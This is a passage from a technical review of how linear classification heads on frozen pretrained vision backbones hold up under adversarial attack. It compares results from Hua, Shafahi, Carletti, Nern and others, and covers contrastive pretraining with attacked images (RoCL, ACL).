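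|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 89.57 / 19.87 | 84.42 / 35.81 | 15.94 | 45% |
| ViT-B, Caltech256 | 82.85 / 32.72 | 79.35 / 48.22 | 15.50 | 32% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 90.33 / 21.91 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 15.39 | 41% |
| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 85.01 / 47.10 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 7.37 | 14% |

Hua and colleagues emphasise the last row and conclude that a linear head's robustness comes mainly from the pretrained backbone, but that row is the most favourable of the four to their conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the choice of head accounts for more than two fifths of the final robust accuracy, and achieving that gain lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

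A linear head can only reweight the features it receives, so the whole 37.30% depends on robust features, and the 15.39-point gain is the part of that robustness that clean training of the head leaves unused. The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows the same effect, but on real robust backbones it amounts to only 7 to 16 points. On standard backbones, the final score is at most 1.62%, so the gain over a clean-trained head can be no more than 1.62 points. Shafahi and colleagues found near-zero robustness for such heads in 2019.

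### Other datasets and a stronger attack

With the robust Swin backbone, Hua and colleagues extended the test to CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), CUB200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs. They also ran AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 for the two datasets of small images and 4/255 for the others.

| Dataset | Clean | PGD-10 at 8/255 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16 | 37.30 | 26.6 at 8/255 |
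| CIFAR-100 | 67.65 | 25.46 | 18.4 at 8/255 |
| Caltech256 | 81.79 | 54.47 | 65.7 at 4/255 |
| CUB200 | 69.88 | 24.56 | 40.4 at 4/255 |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.55 | 45.45 | 73.5 at 4/255, 30.9 at 8/255 |

AutoAttack lowers the linear head's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10.7 points compared with ten-step PGD, and on Stanford Dogs at 8/255 by 14.6 points. For a network whose weights were all adversarially fine-tuned, the drop was only 4.2 points, from 59.12% to 54.9%. Ten-step PGD therefore overestimates the robustness of linear heads more than that of the fully tuned network, and the AutoAttack figure of 26.6% is the better estimate for CIFAR-10. It is still far above both the accuracy from always giving the same answer and anything measured on a standard backbone.

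The main comparison, in the first table, tests the robust backbones at twice the budget used in their pretraining. Judging by the drop on Stanford Dogs from 73.5% to 30.9%, they would score considerably higher at their own budget. The score on Stanford Dogs is high partly because its 120 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so the backbone had already learned to tell them apart under attack.

For the standard backbones, by contrast, the comparison covers only 8/255, the usual benchmark budget. Their near-zero robust accuracy there doesn't rule out a useful linear head at 1/255 or 2/255, where the attacker can move the features less.

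#### When a linear head does well on a robust backbone

On Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs, the adversarially trained linear head had higher PGD accuracy than any of the methods that also changed the backbone, when all of them started from a random head. On the other three datasets it did worse than most of them. Hua and colleagues looked for a way to predict which case applies, and compared two ratios:

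transferred accuracy = (clean accuracy of linear probe − clean accuracy of full fine-tuning) / clean accuracy of full fine-tuning

transferred robustness = (robust accuracy of linear probe − robust accuracy of full fine-tuning) / robust accuracy of full fine-tuning

Both ratios compare a linear probe with full fine-tuning, the first using networks trained on clean images and the second using networks trained on attacked images. For Swin on Caltech256, the clean probe is 3% worse than full fine-tuning in relative terms, and the adversarial probe is 11% better. On CIFAR-10, the clean probe is 8% worse and the adversarial probe is 37% worse. Across 51 models on five datasets, the two ratios had a correlation of 0.896.

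The correlation is useful because a clean probe takes little compute and indicates whether an adversarial one is worth running. But it rests on fewer independent observations than there are points in the plot. Hua and colleagues paired every linear probe with every fully fine-tuned network on the same dataset, so 11 models on CIFAR-10 produce 30 points. Differences between just five datasets could produce much of the trend.

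The correlation also holds only among robust backbones. Features that suit the new task make a linear head more robust only if the backbone is itself robust. A linear head on CLIP's features had 74.88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% robust accuracy.

### A benchmark of forty backbones

Two architectures give limited support for a general claim, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a workshop paper, covers many more. It adapts 40 pretrained backbones, five of them robust, to each of six small datasets: Caltech101, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images of land use. The backbones have roughly 5 to 90 million weights. One of the paper's three procedures is adversarial linear probing for 50 epochs, with ten attack steps at ε = 4/255. It trains the heads with either the usual loss on attacked images or TRADES, which adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty for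 any difference between the predictions on the clean and the attacked image.

The paper then tests each of the 80 combinations of backbone and loss under five conditions on each dataset: clean images, AutoAttack in three norms, and common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. It combines the 30 results for each combination into a Borda score and a sum score. The Borda score comes from ranking all combinations on each test and adding up how many ranks each one is above last place. The sum score is the total of the 30 accuracies, so a perfect classifier would get 30.

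By Borda score, robust backbones take the first eight places in linear probing. DeiT-S, a small transformer, comes first and second with the two losses, followed by the convolutional networks ConvNeXt-T, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B. The fifth robust backbone, a ViT-B, comes only 46th and 54th. By sum score, standard backbones come second, third and fourth. However, 12 of the 30 tests involve no adversary, and a head that averages 67% accuracy on those gets a sum score of 8 from them alone.

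The fairest comparison within the benchmark sets each robust backbone beside the standard one of the same architecture, also trained on ImageNet with 1,000 classes. With the usual adversarial loss, the scores for linear heads are:

| Architecture | Standard backbone, Borda / sum | Robust backbone, Borda / sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 348 / 1.71 | 1889 / 9.13 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 382 / 2.07 | 1644 / 6.45 |
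| ResNet-50 | 675 / 3.47 | 1479 / 6.19 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 447 / 2.87 | 1459 / 2.81 |
| ViT-B | 643 / 2.95 | 578 / 1.45 |

The results for the three medium-sized architectures, with 25 to 30 million weights, match those of Hua and colleagues on both scores. The results for the two large architectures match less closely, and those for ViT-B contradict Hua and colleagues' findings.

Large robust backbones may have scored low mainly because the training budget left their heads poorly trained, rather than because of their features. A sum score of 1.45 over 30 tests is an average accuracy of under 5%, whereas a linear head on Hua and colleagues' robust ViT-B, which had different weights, reached 79% clean accuracy on Caltech256. The benchmark used batches of 1,042 images, and its flower dataset has 1,020 training images, so 50 epochs give the head only about 50 updates on that dataset. Every configuration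 also had the same 140 minutes to search for good settings, and a large network can complete fewer trials in that time than a small one.

#### Tenth place at chance level

Two heads on a standard backbone, EfficientNet-B0, rank ninth and tenth by Borda score, with sum scores of 0.98 and 0.54. Random guessing on these six datasets would give accuracies between 0.5% and 4.8%, which add up to 0.109 for one test condition and about 0.55 for all five. The tenth-place head therefore performs at chance level overall, yet it ranks above a standard Swin-B head with a sum score of 8.00.

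A chance-level head must lose to the Swin-B head on most of the clean and corrupted images, so it can only make up the difference on the 18 tests with adversarial attacks. To finish tenth, it must also beat most of the other heads on those tests. Linear heads on some thirty standard backbones thus appear to do worse than guessing under attack, as the 10% comparison shows for CIFAR-10. This is an inference from aggregate scores. The paper leaves the separate accuracies for each attack to its code repository, so it has no figure to compare with 35.81% or 0.21%.

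### Work since 2025

Ngnawé and colleagues cite as a known result that adversarial linear probing fails on standard backbones, but their own experiments retrain the backbone. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the standard-backbone measurements on the same datasets and published the accuracies.

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) tests Hua and colleagues' two-stage procedure, which trains a robust linear head on a robust backbone and then fine-tunes the whole network. Replacing PGD with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, made no significant difference when only the linear stage used FGSM. With FGSM in both stages, final robust accuracy was 0.08 points lower at a budget of 4/255 and 1.22 points lower at 8/255, and training with PGD took 4.2 times as long. If a one-step attack is good enough to train the head,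 imprecise inner maximisation is probably not what limits linear heads on robust backbones.

Recent work has tested frozen features from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. In 2025 Yagoda and colleagues trained classification heads on frozen diffusion encoders and reported robustness slightly below that of adversarially trained networks. Their encoders add random noise to each test image, which can make an attack less effective. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the robust accuracy of one configuration, reported as 46.0% under AutoAttack, could fall to 17.3% when the attacker averages over the noise. That configuration used an attention head, which can combine features in ways that a linear head cannot. The 2026 paper also describes a linear probe trained on a diffusion model for CIFAR-10, with the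 noise fixed so that the attack faced a deterministic network. It concludes that diffusion features still need robust training to compete with adversarially trained classifiers.

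## Does a robust backbone stay robust when its last layer is retrained on clean images?

If a robust backbone stayed robust with any new head, one round of adversarial training could serve many tasks, and each new task would need only ordinary training of a linear layer. Shafahi and colleagues (2019) retrained the last layers of robust networks on clean images and found no loss of robust accuracy. But Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, did the same with networks trained at many budgets and found losses of up to 14 points. The results differ much less when one compares networks of similar robustness.

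### Unfreezing a robust network block by block

Shafahi and colleagues started with two adversarially trained wide residual networks (convolutional networks with shortcut connections), one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, both at ε = 8/255. They divided each network into 17 blocks, reset the last k blocks to random weights, and trained only those blocks on clean images for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Then they attacked the retrained networks with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Before retraining, the CIFAR-10 network had 45.84% accuracy under this attack and the CIFAR-100 network had 22.76%.

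When they retrained only the linear layer and the batch normalisation just before it, robust accuracy rose slightly. Robust accuracy suddenly dropped as they unfroze more blocks. They concluded that the robustness of these networks comes mainly from their deep features, and that clean training on top of those features preserves it.

The slight rise is probably not real. In a related experiment, Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the robust CIFAR-100 network on clean images, with a penalty for moving the penultimate features away from their original values. In one setting, accuracy under PGD rose from 22.76% to 24.31%, but accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack barely changed, from 23.16% to 23.17%. Clean training tends to make a network more confident, which weakens PGD. The CW loss has no softmax, so it does not flatten out when the network is very confident. The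 block experiment used PGD alone, so it could have missed a real loss of a point or two, but it is unlikely to have missed a collapse.

### Moving the robust features to a new dataset

The same paper trained linear heads on clean images from a different dataset, with the backbone frozen. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Source and target | Budget | Standard source, clean / PGD | Robust source, clean / PGD / CW |
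|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05 / 0.00 | 72.05 / 17.70 / 17.43 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66 / 0.00 | 41.59 / 11.63 / 9.68 |
| Half of CIFAR-100 to the other half | 8/255 | 71.44 / 0.00 | 58.48 / 15.86 / 15.30 |
| Half of CIFAR-100 to the same half | 8/255 | 80.20 / 0.00 | 64.96 / 25.16 / 25.56 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49 / 0.01 | 88.33 / 22.66 / 26.01 |
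| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84 / 0.05 | 68.88 / 15.21 / 18.34 |

Robust backbones therefore give a modest amount of robustness to a head trained only on clean images, and standard backbones give none. On CIFAR-10, the retrained head's 17.70% accuracy under attack is less than 8 points above the 10% that a constant answer would score, while the network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself reached 45.84%. With the ImageNet backbone, the retrained head reached 22.66%, compared with 53.11% for the same architecture adversarially trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

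Shafahi and colleagues describe the ImageNet result more favourably. Their source network had about 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and they say that the CIFAR-10 classifier keeps most of it. However, choosing among 10 classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000. Under attack, the source network kept about 46% of its correct answers, while the CIFAR-10 classifier kept 26%. They also compare the average of the two half-CIFAR-100 results (61.72% clean, 20.51% robust) with a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes (59.87% clean, 22.76% robust). This comparison also favours the transferred heads, because each chooses among only 50 classes.

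These figures are also low by later standards. In 2022, Nern and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 heads on clean images, using a robust CIFAR-100 backbone, and measured 70.9% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy, again with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The clean accuracy is about the same as in 2019, but the robust accuracy is more than twice as high. The most likely reason is a better backbone, since theirs came from a newer form of adversarial training with stronger data augmentation. They also trained the head differently, for 20 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.01.

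Clean-trained heads have an advantage when data is scarce. Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 training images per class and compared a clean-trained head on the robust ImageNet backbone with adversarial training from scratch and adversarial fine-tuning of the ImageNet network. The clean-trained head had the best clean and robust accuracy when there were very few images per class. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust than the clean-trained head, but it took about three times as long and its clean accuracy stayed lower.

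A new head also needs features that can tell the new classes apart. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) tested this with backbones trained to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur rather than adversarial attacks. Linear heads on CIFAR-10 backbones averaged 11% to 24% accuracy over clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Networks trained on clean CIFAR-100 images, with no special protection against corruption, averaged 51% to 55%.

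#### Deeper heads and slightly movable backbones

On CIFAR-100, the linear head over the robust ImageNet backbone reached only 88.84% accuracy on its clean training images. Shafahi and colleagues therefore tried heads with hidden layers of 2,048 units. One hidden layer was enough to reach 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy did not improve.

Accuracy under PGD rose with the number of hidden layers in the head, even on the standard backbone, where it was 0.03%, 0.09%, 0.31% and 6.61% with one, two, three and five hidden layers. The researchers suspected that the softmax had saturated, so they repeated the test with the CW attack. Accuracy on the standard backbone fell to 0.00%, which showed that the 6.61% was due to gradient masking, while the heads on the robust backbone stayed robust. All these heads were trained only on clean images, so their failure on the standard backbone does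 not rule out a robust non-linear readout of its features.

Letting the backbone change slightly improved the results, while adding layers to the head did not. With a moderate penalty on feature changes, the CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 classifier reached 79.35% clean and 17.61% robust accuracy, which is 7 points more clean accuracy than with the frozen backbone, with almost the same robustness. With almost no penalty, it reached 89.07% clean but only 0.61% robust accuracy. Nern and colleagues saw the same loss of robustness when they fine-tuned their whole CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images with no penalty, which gave 94.2% clean and 3.9% robust accuracy.

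### Retraining the head at many budgets

Carletti and colleagues kept the dataset the same and varied the budget of the original adversarial training. They froze each robust backbone, reset the linear layer, and trained it for 15 epochs on clean images from the dataset on which the backbone had learned. They then tested with 20 steps of PGD at the training budget. All budgets here are in the ℓ2 norm. The results for a small residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and a larger one (ResNet-50) on ImageNet, in per cent, were:

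| Dataset and budget | Clean, original → retrained head | Robust, original → retrained head | Share of robust accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | 88.34 → 88.78 | 68.30 → 67.16 | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | 80.14 → 82.53 | 51.44 → 46.77 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | 64.43 → 72.23 | 33.38 → 20.36 | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 3 | 59.25 → 67.69 | 22.85 → 8.71 | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 4 | 46.54 → 56.48 | 16.26 → 4.87 | 30% |
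| ImageNet, ε = 0.5 | 73.16 → 73.19 | 63.41 → 62.31 | 98% |
| ImageNet, ε = 3 | 62.83 → 64.06 | 38.94 → 34.53 | 89% |
| ImageNet, ε = 5 | 56.13 → 58.70 | 27.78 → 22.10 | 80% |

At the smallest budget, retraining the last layer on clean images changes almost nothing. At ε = 3 on CIFAR-10, it raises clean accuracy by 8.44 points but, with the same features, lowers robust accuracy from 22.85% to 8.71%, which is below the 10% that always predicting the same class would get.

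The loss is smaller on ImageNet at the same ε, but the same ε is a tighter limit on larger images. A Euclidean budget of 3, spread evenly over the image, allows a change of about 14/255 per colour value on CIFAR but only about 2/255 on the usual ImageNet input, which has 49 times as many values.

### How far the two studies really disagree

Carletti and colleagues present their work partly as a check on the 2019 result. That result rested on two models, not one as they say, but both used the same architecture and the same perturbation budget, 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. There is no exact conversion between the norms, but one can still match the networks by their accuracies before retraining.

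The two networks are very closely matched on CIFAR-100. Shafahi and colleagues' network had 59.87% clean and 22.76% robust accuracy. Carletti and colleagues' network for ε = 1 had 57.97% and 22.50%, and retraining its head lowered robust accuracy by only 1.06 points. PGD could have missed a loss that small in the 2019 experiment, so the studies don't conflict on CIFAR-100.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to reconcile. Shafahi and colleagues' network had 45.84% robust accuracy, between those of the networks for ε = 1 and ε = 2, which lost 4.67 and 13.02 points. But its clean accuracy resembles that of the network for ε = 0.5, which lost 1.14 points. Differences in perturbation budget explain why the largest losses appear only in the 2022 study, but probably leave a few points on CIFAR-10 unexplained.

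The norm probably does not explain the rest. Neither study retrained heads in both norms, but Hua and colleagues worked in the ℓ∞ norm and found that a linear head on a robust backbone was more robust after adversarial training than after clean training. Clean training can therefore leave available robustness unused in that norm too. However, *Robustness through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a clean-trained linear head did better than an adversarially trained one on the paper's own self-supervised robust backbone.

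Learning rate and length of training could matter more. Shafahi and colleagues took 20,000 small steps. Carletti and colleagues trained for fifteen epochs on CIFAR-10, which is about 5,900 steps if they kept the batch size of 128 from their original networks. They do not report the head's learning rate, so Shafahi and colleagues' head may have moved less despite taking more steps.

#### How clean training can find the fragile features

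An invented example shows why this would matter. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. Feature one equals y for 90% of images and −y for the rest. Feature two equals 0.1y for 99% of images and −0.1y for the rest, and the two features' errors are independent. The attacker can shift both features by 0.2 at once, which is too little to change the sign of feature one but enough to reverse feature two whenever it is correct.

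The first gradient step on clean images, starting from zero weights, moves the weights in proportion to the average of y times each feature, which is 0.8 for feature one and 0.098 for feature two. The head then follows feature one and has 90% clean and 90% robust accuracy. If training continues until the logistic loss reaches its minimum, the weights become ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and 10 · ln 99 ≈ 46. Whenever the features disagree, the head now follows feature two. It has 99% clean accuracy, but under attack even an image with both features right has a margin of

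2.2 · (1 − 0.2) + 46 · (0.1 − 0.2) ≈ −2.8

so robust accuracy is zero. With a weaker attacker, who can shift each feature by only 0.02, the same fully trained head keeps 99% robust accuracy.

Both a small budget and an early stop can thus make clean retraining look harmless. This fits Carletti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, where the heads that gain much clean accuracy also lose much robust accuracy. The pattern is less regular at small budgets. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, the new head was slightly worse on both measures. Separating the effect of training length from that of budget would require tracking clean and robust accuracy throughout a head's training, at several learning rates on the same backbone, which neither study does.

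Weight decay might help because it penalises the large weights that small features need to matter. Nern and colleagues tried it on their CIFAR-100 backbone. For CIFAR-10, it reduced the gap between the clean and the adversarial loss from 0.74 to 0.46. But it also halved the size of the weights, and halving every weight shrinks the loss gap without changing any predictions. Relative to the size of the weights, the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.11, so this result is not evidence that weight decay makes the predictions more robust.

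Clean data can be enough if the method of learning from it is robust. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for artificial tasks in which each class follows a normal distribution. After adversarial pretraining on many such tasks, a deep enough linear transformer given clean labelled examples of a new task in its input reaches, in the limit, the lowest possible error under attack. Its weights stay fixed on the new task, but pretraining has already shaped how it uses the examples, whereas ordinary gradient descent on a linear head has not been shaped this way.

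### Information that the robust network's own classifier ignores

A new head improves clean accuracy even though the features have not changed. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*. If one starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a robust network's penultimate features match those of a photograph, the result looks much like the photograph, even when the photograph is unlike the training data. The features must therefore retain details that the classification task does not need.

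Terzi and colleagues argue that adversarial training leaves this information in the features but keeps the network's own classifier from using it. To measure what the network effectively uses, they add random noise to its weights, with the most noise on weights that matter least to the loss, and ask how much information about the image remains in the features. They show analytically that adversarial training reduces this remaining information, under approximations that include small perturbations.

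If the features really contain unused information, it should help on other tasks. Researchers took robust and standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained the linear layer and the batch normalisation before it on clean images from other datasets. The robust features gave 58.34% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 36.6% for the standard features, and 88.11% compared with 64.17% on handwritten digits. With backbones trained on ImageNet, the robust features gave 93.78% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.72% for the standard features, and other experiments from 2020 also found that robust features did better. On dog breeds, which overlap with ImageNet's own classes, the standard features were more accurate, at 88.39% compared with 66.25%.

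These results partly contradict Shafahi and colleagues, who found higher clean accuracy with the standard source in all six of their comparisons. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the two papers' scores are similar for robust features (41.59% and 44.92%) but very different for standard features (49.66% and 35.76%). The training recipe seems to strongly affect the standard baseline, so neither paper alone is a reliable guide to the size of the gap between the two kinds of features.

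Carletti and colleagues test this more directly, because they keep the original task. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 4, training a new head on the same features raised clean accuracy from 27.42% to 39.56% but lowered robust accuracy from 6.35% to 1.67%. The backbone contained useful information that its first head did not use, and much of that information was vulnerable to attack. The researchers suggest that it may be left over from early in adversarial training, when the attacks are still too weak to train the network to avoid vulnerable features.

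Briefly retraining layers other than the last on clean images can also raise clean accuracy. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) describes a robust ImageNet network whose clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73% after a few epochs of training only its batch normalisation layers. The experiment does not establish how much robustness the network lost.

### What it means to call a representation robust

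Terzi and colleagues also claim that any model built on robust features has to be robust. Their argument uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change to the image affects the features or the scores. Summed over all directions of change, the Fisher information of a linear head's scores cannot exceed that of the features:

tr F(scores | image) ≤ tr F(features | image)

The inequality limits how sensitive the scores are, but it does not constrain the margin between the classes. In the invented example, a head that uses only feature two is no more sensitive than the two features together, yet the attacker reverses all its correct predictions. The 2022 paper, which Terzi and Susto also wrote with a third author, concludes that the latent space of robust networks is "not inherently robust".

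Nern and colleagues' condition for a robust prediction includes the margin. A prediction is safe if the feature displacement is no longer than the distance from φ(x) to the nearest class boundary. This is the earlier formula for a Euclidean feature ball, with the length of the displacement as the radius. The displacement depends only on the backbone, so changing the head can change the distance to the boundary but not the displacement.

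The direction in which an attack moves the features also matters. On CIFAR-10, 42.2% of the test images kept their correct label under Nern and colleagues' attack, but only 13.4% had features that always moved less than the distance to the nearest decision boundary. For most of the robust images, then, the attack could move the features far enough to cross a boundary, but not in the direction needed to cross it. A new head with boundaries at other angles can lose that protection even if the backbone doesn't change.

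Robustness also depends on the images. Nern and colleagues tested clean heads on one robust ImageNet backbone at a budget of only 1/255. Under attack, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 85.3% on photographs of landscapes and buildings, from 92% to 16% on CIFAR-10, and from 87% to 0% on small pictures of clothing. The average feature displacement was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on the landscapes and buildings, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on the clothing. Nern and colleagues attribute the increase to the shift away from the pretraining data, which here comes from enlarging low-resolution images to ImageNet size.

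A backbone is therefore robust, for a given kind of image and attack budget, if its features allow a robust head. Training the head on clean images may produce a robust one, and usually comes close at small budgets, but the same features can also support heads that are more accurate on clean images and fail under attack.

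## Do self-supervised or larger pretrained backbones give a linear head more to work with?

A linear head's accuracy under attack depends on whether its backbone trained on attacked images, with or without labels. Most of the standard backbones described so far learned from class labels, which might have explained their failure under attack. But self-supervised backbones, which learn from images without labels, fail too. On CIFAR-10, linear heads on ordinary self-supervised backbones keep less than 4% accuracy under attack. When the self-supervised training includes attacked images, the heads keep between 30% and 48%.

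### What a backbone learns without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image. In SimCLR, a widely used form, random cropping and colour distortion turn each image into two views. The backbone maps a view to features φ(x), and a small extra network, the projector, maps these to a vector z. If z⁺ is the vector for the other view of the same image, and z⁻ stands for the vectors of views of other images, training minimises

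−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(z, z⁻)/τ) ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the two views of one image have similar vectors and other images have different ones. After training, one discards the projector and trains a linear head on φ(x). Masked-image modelling works differently: it hides patches of the image, and the network learns to predict them from the rest.

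Self-supervised training may produce more robust features than training with labels, where any pattern that separates the classes lowers the loss, however faint. A contrastive network has to rely on patterns that remain after cropping and colour changes, and a masked-image network has to predict visible content. But random changes are much milder than an attack, so a feature that is stable across thousands of random crops can still change completely under one well-chosen perturbation.

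Li and colleagues tested whether brittle features from a supervised network are useful to self-supervised networks. They built a mislabelled version of CIFAR-10, much like that of Ilyas and colleagues. They altered each image so that its features in a standard network moved towards those of an unrelated image, then gave it that image's label. They trained networks on these images and divided their test accuracy by that of the same kind of network trained on ordinary images. The ratio was 0.91 for supervised learning, 0.51 for diffusion models, 0.43 for contrastive learning and 0.31 for masked-image modelling. They concluded that the brittle features are shortcuts that work only for supervised training.

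The test is biased toward that conclusion, because only a faint pattern in each image matches its label, and little in label-free training pushes a network to preserve that pattern. A low ratio is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't mean that self-supervised backbones are free of brittle features. Contrastive networks, for example, seem to have their own. When Li and colleagues extracted such features from a contrastive network instead, contrastive training on them gave 60.02% accuracy, while supervised training gave only 18.71%.

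### Linear heads on ordinary self-supervised backbones

Li and colleagues also measured robustness directly. They trained a ResNet-18 with contrastive learning, a small vision transformer with masked-image modelling, and a diffusion model, along with a supervised ResNet-18 for comparison. For the diffusion model, they averaged one intermediate layer's activations over the image to get a feature vector. They froze each backbone and trained a linear head on clean images for 30 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 and ordinary data augmentation.

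They repeated this with the "robust" datasets described earlier, which contain images altered to match the features of a robust network. If those images contain only robust features, a backbone trained on them should support a robust head. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, in per cent:

| Backbone trained on | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
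| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 3.41 | 0.00 |
| "Robust" images from a supervised network | 0.23 | 2.73 | 2.54 | 3.52 |
| "Robust" images from a contrastive network | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 2.21 |

All twelve scores are below the 10% that always giving the same answer would get. The masked-image and diffusion backbones do slightly better than the contrastive one on ordinary images, but this is weak evidence that their features are better. The backbones differ in architecture, and the first two process images with some randomness, which can hinder an attack. Li and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using a version of AutoAttack designed for randomized networks.

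The supervised results on "robust" images are less settled. For a dataset built from an ℓ2-robust network, the 2023 conference version of the paper reported 6.36% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD and 0.54% under AutoAttack, both at 4/255. The 14.35% and 12.37% quoted earlier come from a 2024 revision. In that revision, random crops raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.27% without augmentation to 12.47%. The revised 12.37% is only slightly above what a constant answer would score, but the claim that supervised training on these images yields almost no robustness no longer holds. The self-supervised results did not change, and their heads had already been trained with augmentation.

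These experiments also show why an attack has to include the head, since a contrastive backbone can look quite robust when the attack targets only its pretraining task. Perturbations that maximised the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. Perturbations that pushed the features as far as possible from their clean values lowered it to 33.20%, and those that maximised the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%.

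All these heads were trained on clean images, so their scores don't show what adversarial training of the head could achieve. The closest test of that on an ordinary backbone trained without class labels is Hua and colleagues' CLIP experiment, where an adversarially trained head scored 0.00% on CIFAR-10.

### Attacking the images during contrastive training

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) adds adversarial examples to pretraining. Its method, RoCL, perturbs one view of an image to maximise the contrastive loss, so that the network confuses the image with others. It then trains the network to represent the perturbed view similarly to clean views of the same image. The attack needs no class labels because the contrastive loss only requires the network to tell an image apart from other images.

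Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar method, ACL. Its best version adds together two contrastive losses, one for two clean views and one for two attacked views. Clean and attacked images share the convolutional weights but have separate batch normalisation, because their feature statistics differ. After pretraining, one can run the backbone with either set of batch normalisation layers.

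Both papers froze the backbone and trained heads on either clean or attacked images. The next table gives the heads' percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10, for clean images and under PGD. The RoCL and SimCLR tests used 20 PGD steps at 8/255.

| Backbone | Clean-trained head, clean / PGD | Adversarially trained head, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-18 | 91.25 / 0.63 | not tested |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 92.69 / 0.07 | not tested |
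| RoCL, ResNet-18 | 83.71 / 40.27 | 80.43 / 47.69 |
| RoCL, ResNet-50 | 85.99 / 43.56 | 80.79 / 45.33 |
| ACL, ResNet-18, normalisation for clean images | 91.02 / 0.20 | 82.63 / 0.28 |
| ACL, ResNet-18, normalisation for attacked images | 79.76 / 30.31 | 74.22 / 44.22 |

RoCL with an adversarially trained head is about as robust as a supervised ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples, which had 81.63% clean and 44.50% robust accuracy in the same test. Labels are therefore not essential for learning robust features. With ResNet-50, however, the supervised method TRADES reached 53.49% robust accuracy, 8 points more than RoCL's best head.

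These robust accuracies are probably too high. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' clean-trained head only from 40.27% to 39.74%, but Hua and colleagues' linear head on CIFAR-10 scored more than 10 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Kim and colleagues also report that RoCL resists ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks better than supervised adversarial training does, but their ℓ2 attack looks weak. It left an ordinary supervised network with 12.96% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, whereas Ilyas and colleagues measured 0.0% for theirs at the same budget.

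#### One set of weights, two normalisations

The two ACL rows have the same convolutional weights but use different batch normalisation. An adversarially trained head gets 0.28% robust accuracy with the normalisation for clean images and 44.22% with the normalisation for attacked images. A linear head cannot undo the effect of changing the normalisation, because batch normalisation acts at many depths and changes which units are active in later layers. The head could compensate by changing its weights if only the scale of the final features differed.

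This version of the critical test is also unusually well controlled. The architecture, training images and convolutional weights are all the same, so differences in training recipe cannot explain the gap. The normalisation for clean images even gives better features for ordinary classification, with 91.02% clean accuracy compared with 79.76%. The network with this normalisation is not strictly a standard backbone, because its convolutional weights were also trained on attacked images. This makes its failure more striking, since robust features were available from the same weights.

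#### How much the adversarially trained head adds

On the ACL backbone, adversarial training of the head adds 13.9 points of robust accuracy, close to the 15 or 16 points that Hua and colleagues found in three of their four comparisons. On RoCL it adds 7.4 points with ResNet-18 and only 1.8 with ResNet-50. The gain may arise because contrastive training stabilises the projector's output z, whereas the head takes φ(x) as input. The projector can filter out changes in φ(x) that would affect a clean-trained head.

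*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) proposes AdvCL, which compares three views of each image, including an attacked one, and also trains on pseudo-labels made by clustering another network's features. An ordinary self-supervised model, SimCLR trained on ImageNet, worked best as that other network, but it was used only to group the images. AdvCL beat the paper's baselines by a large margin with both kinds of head.

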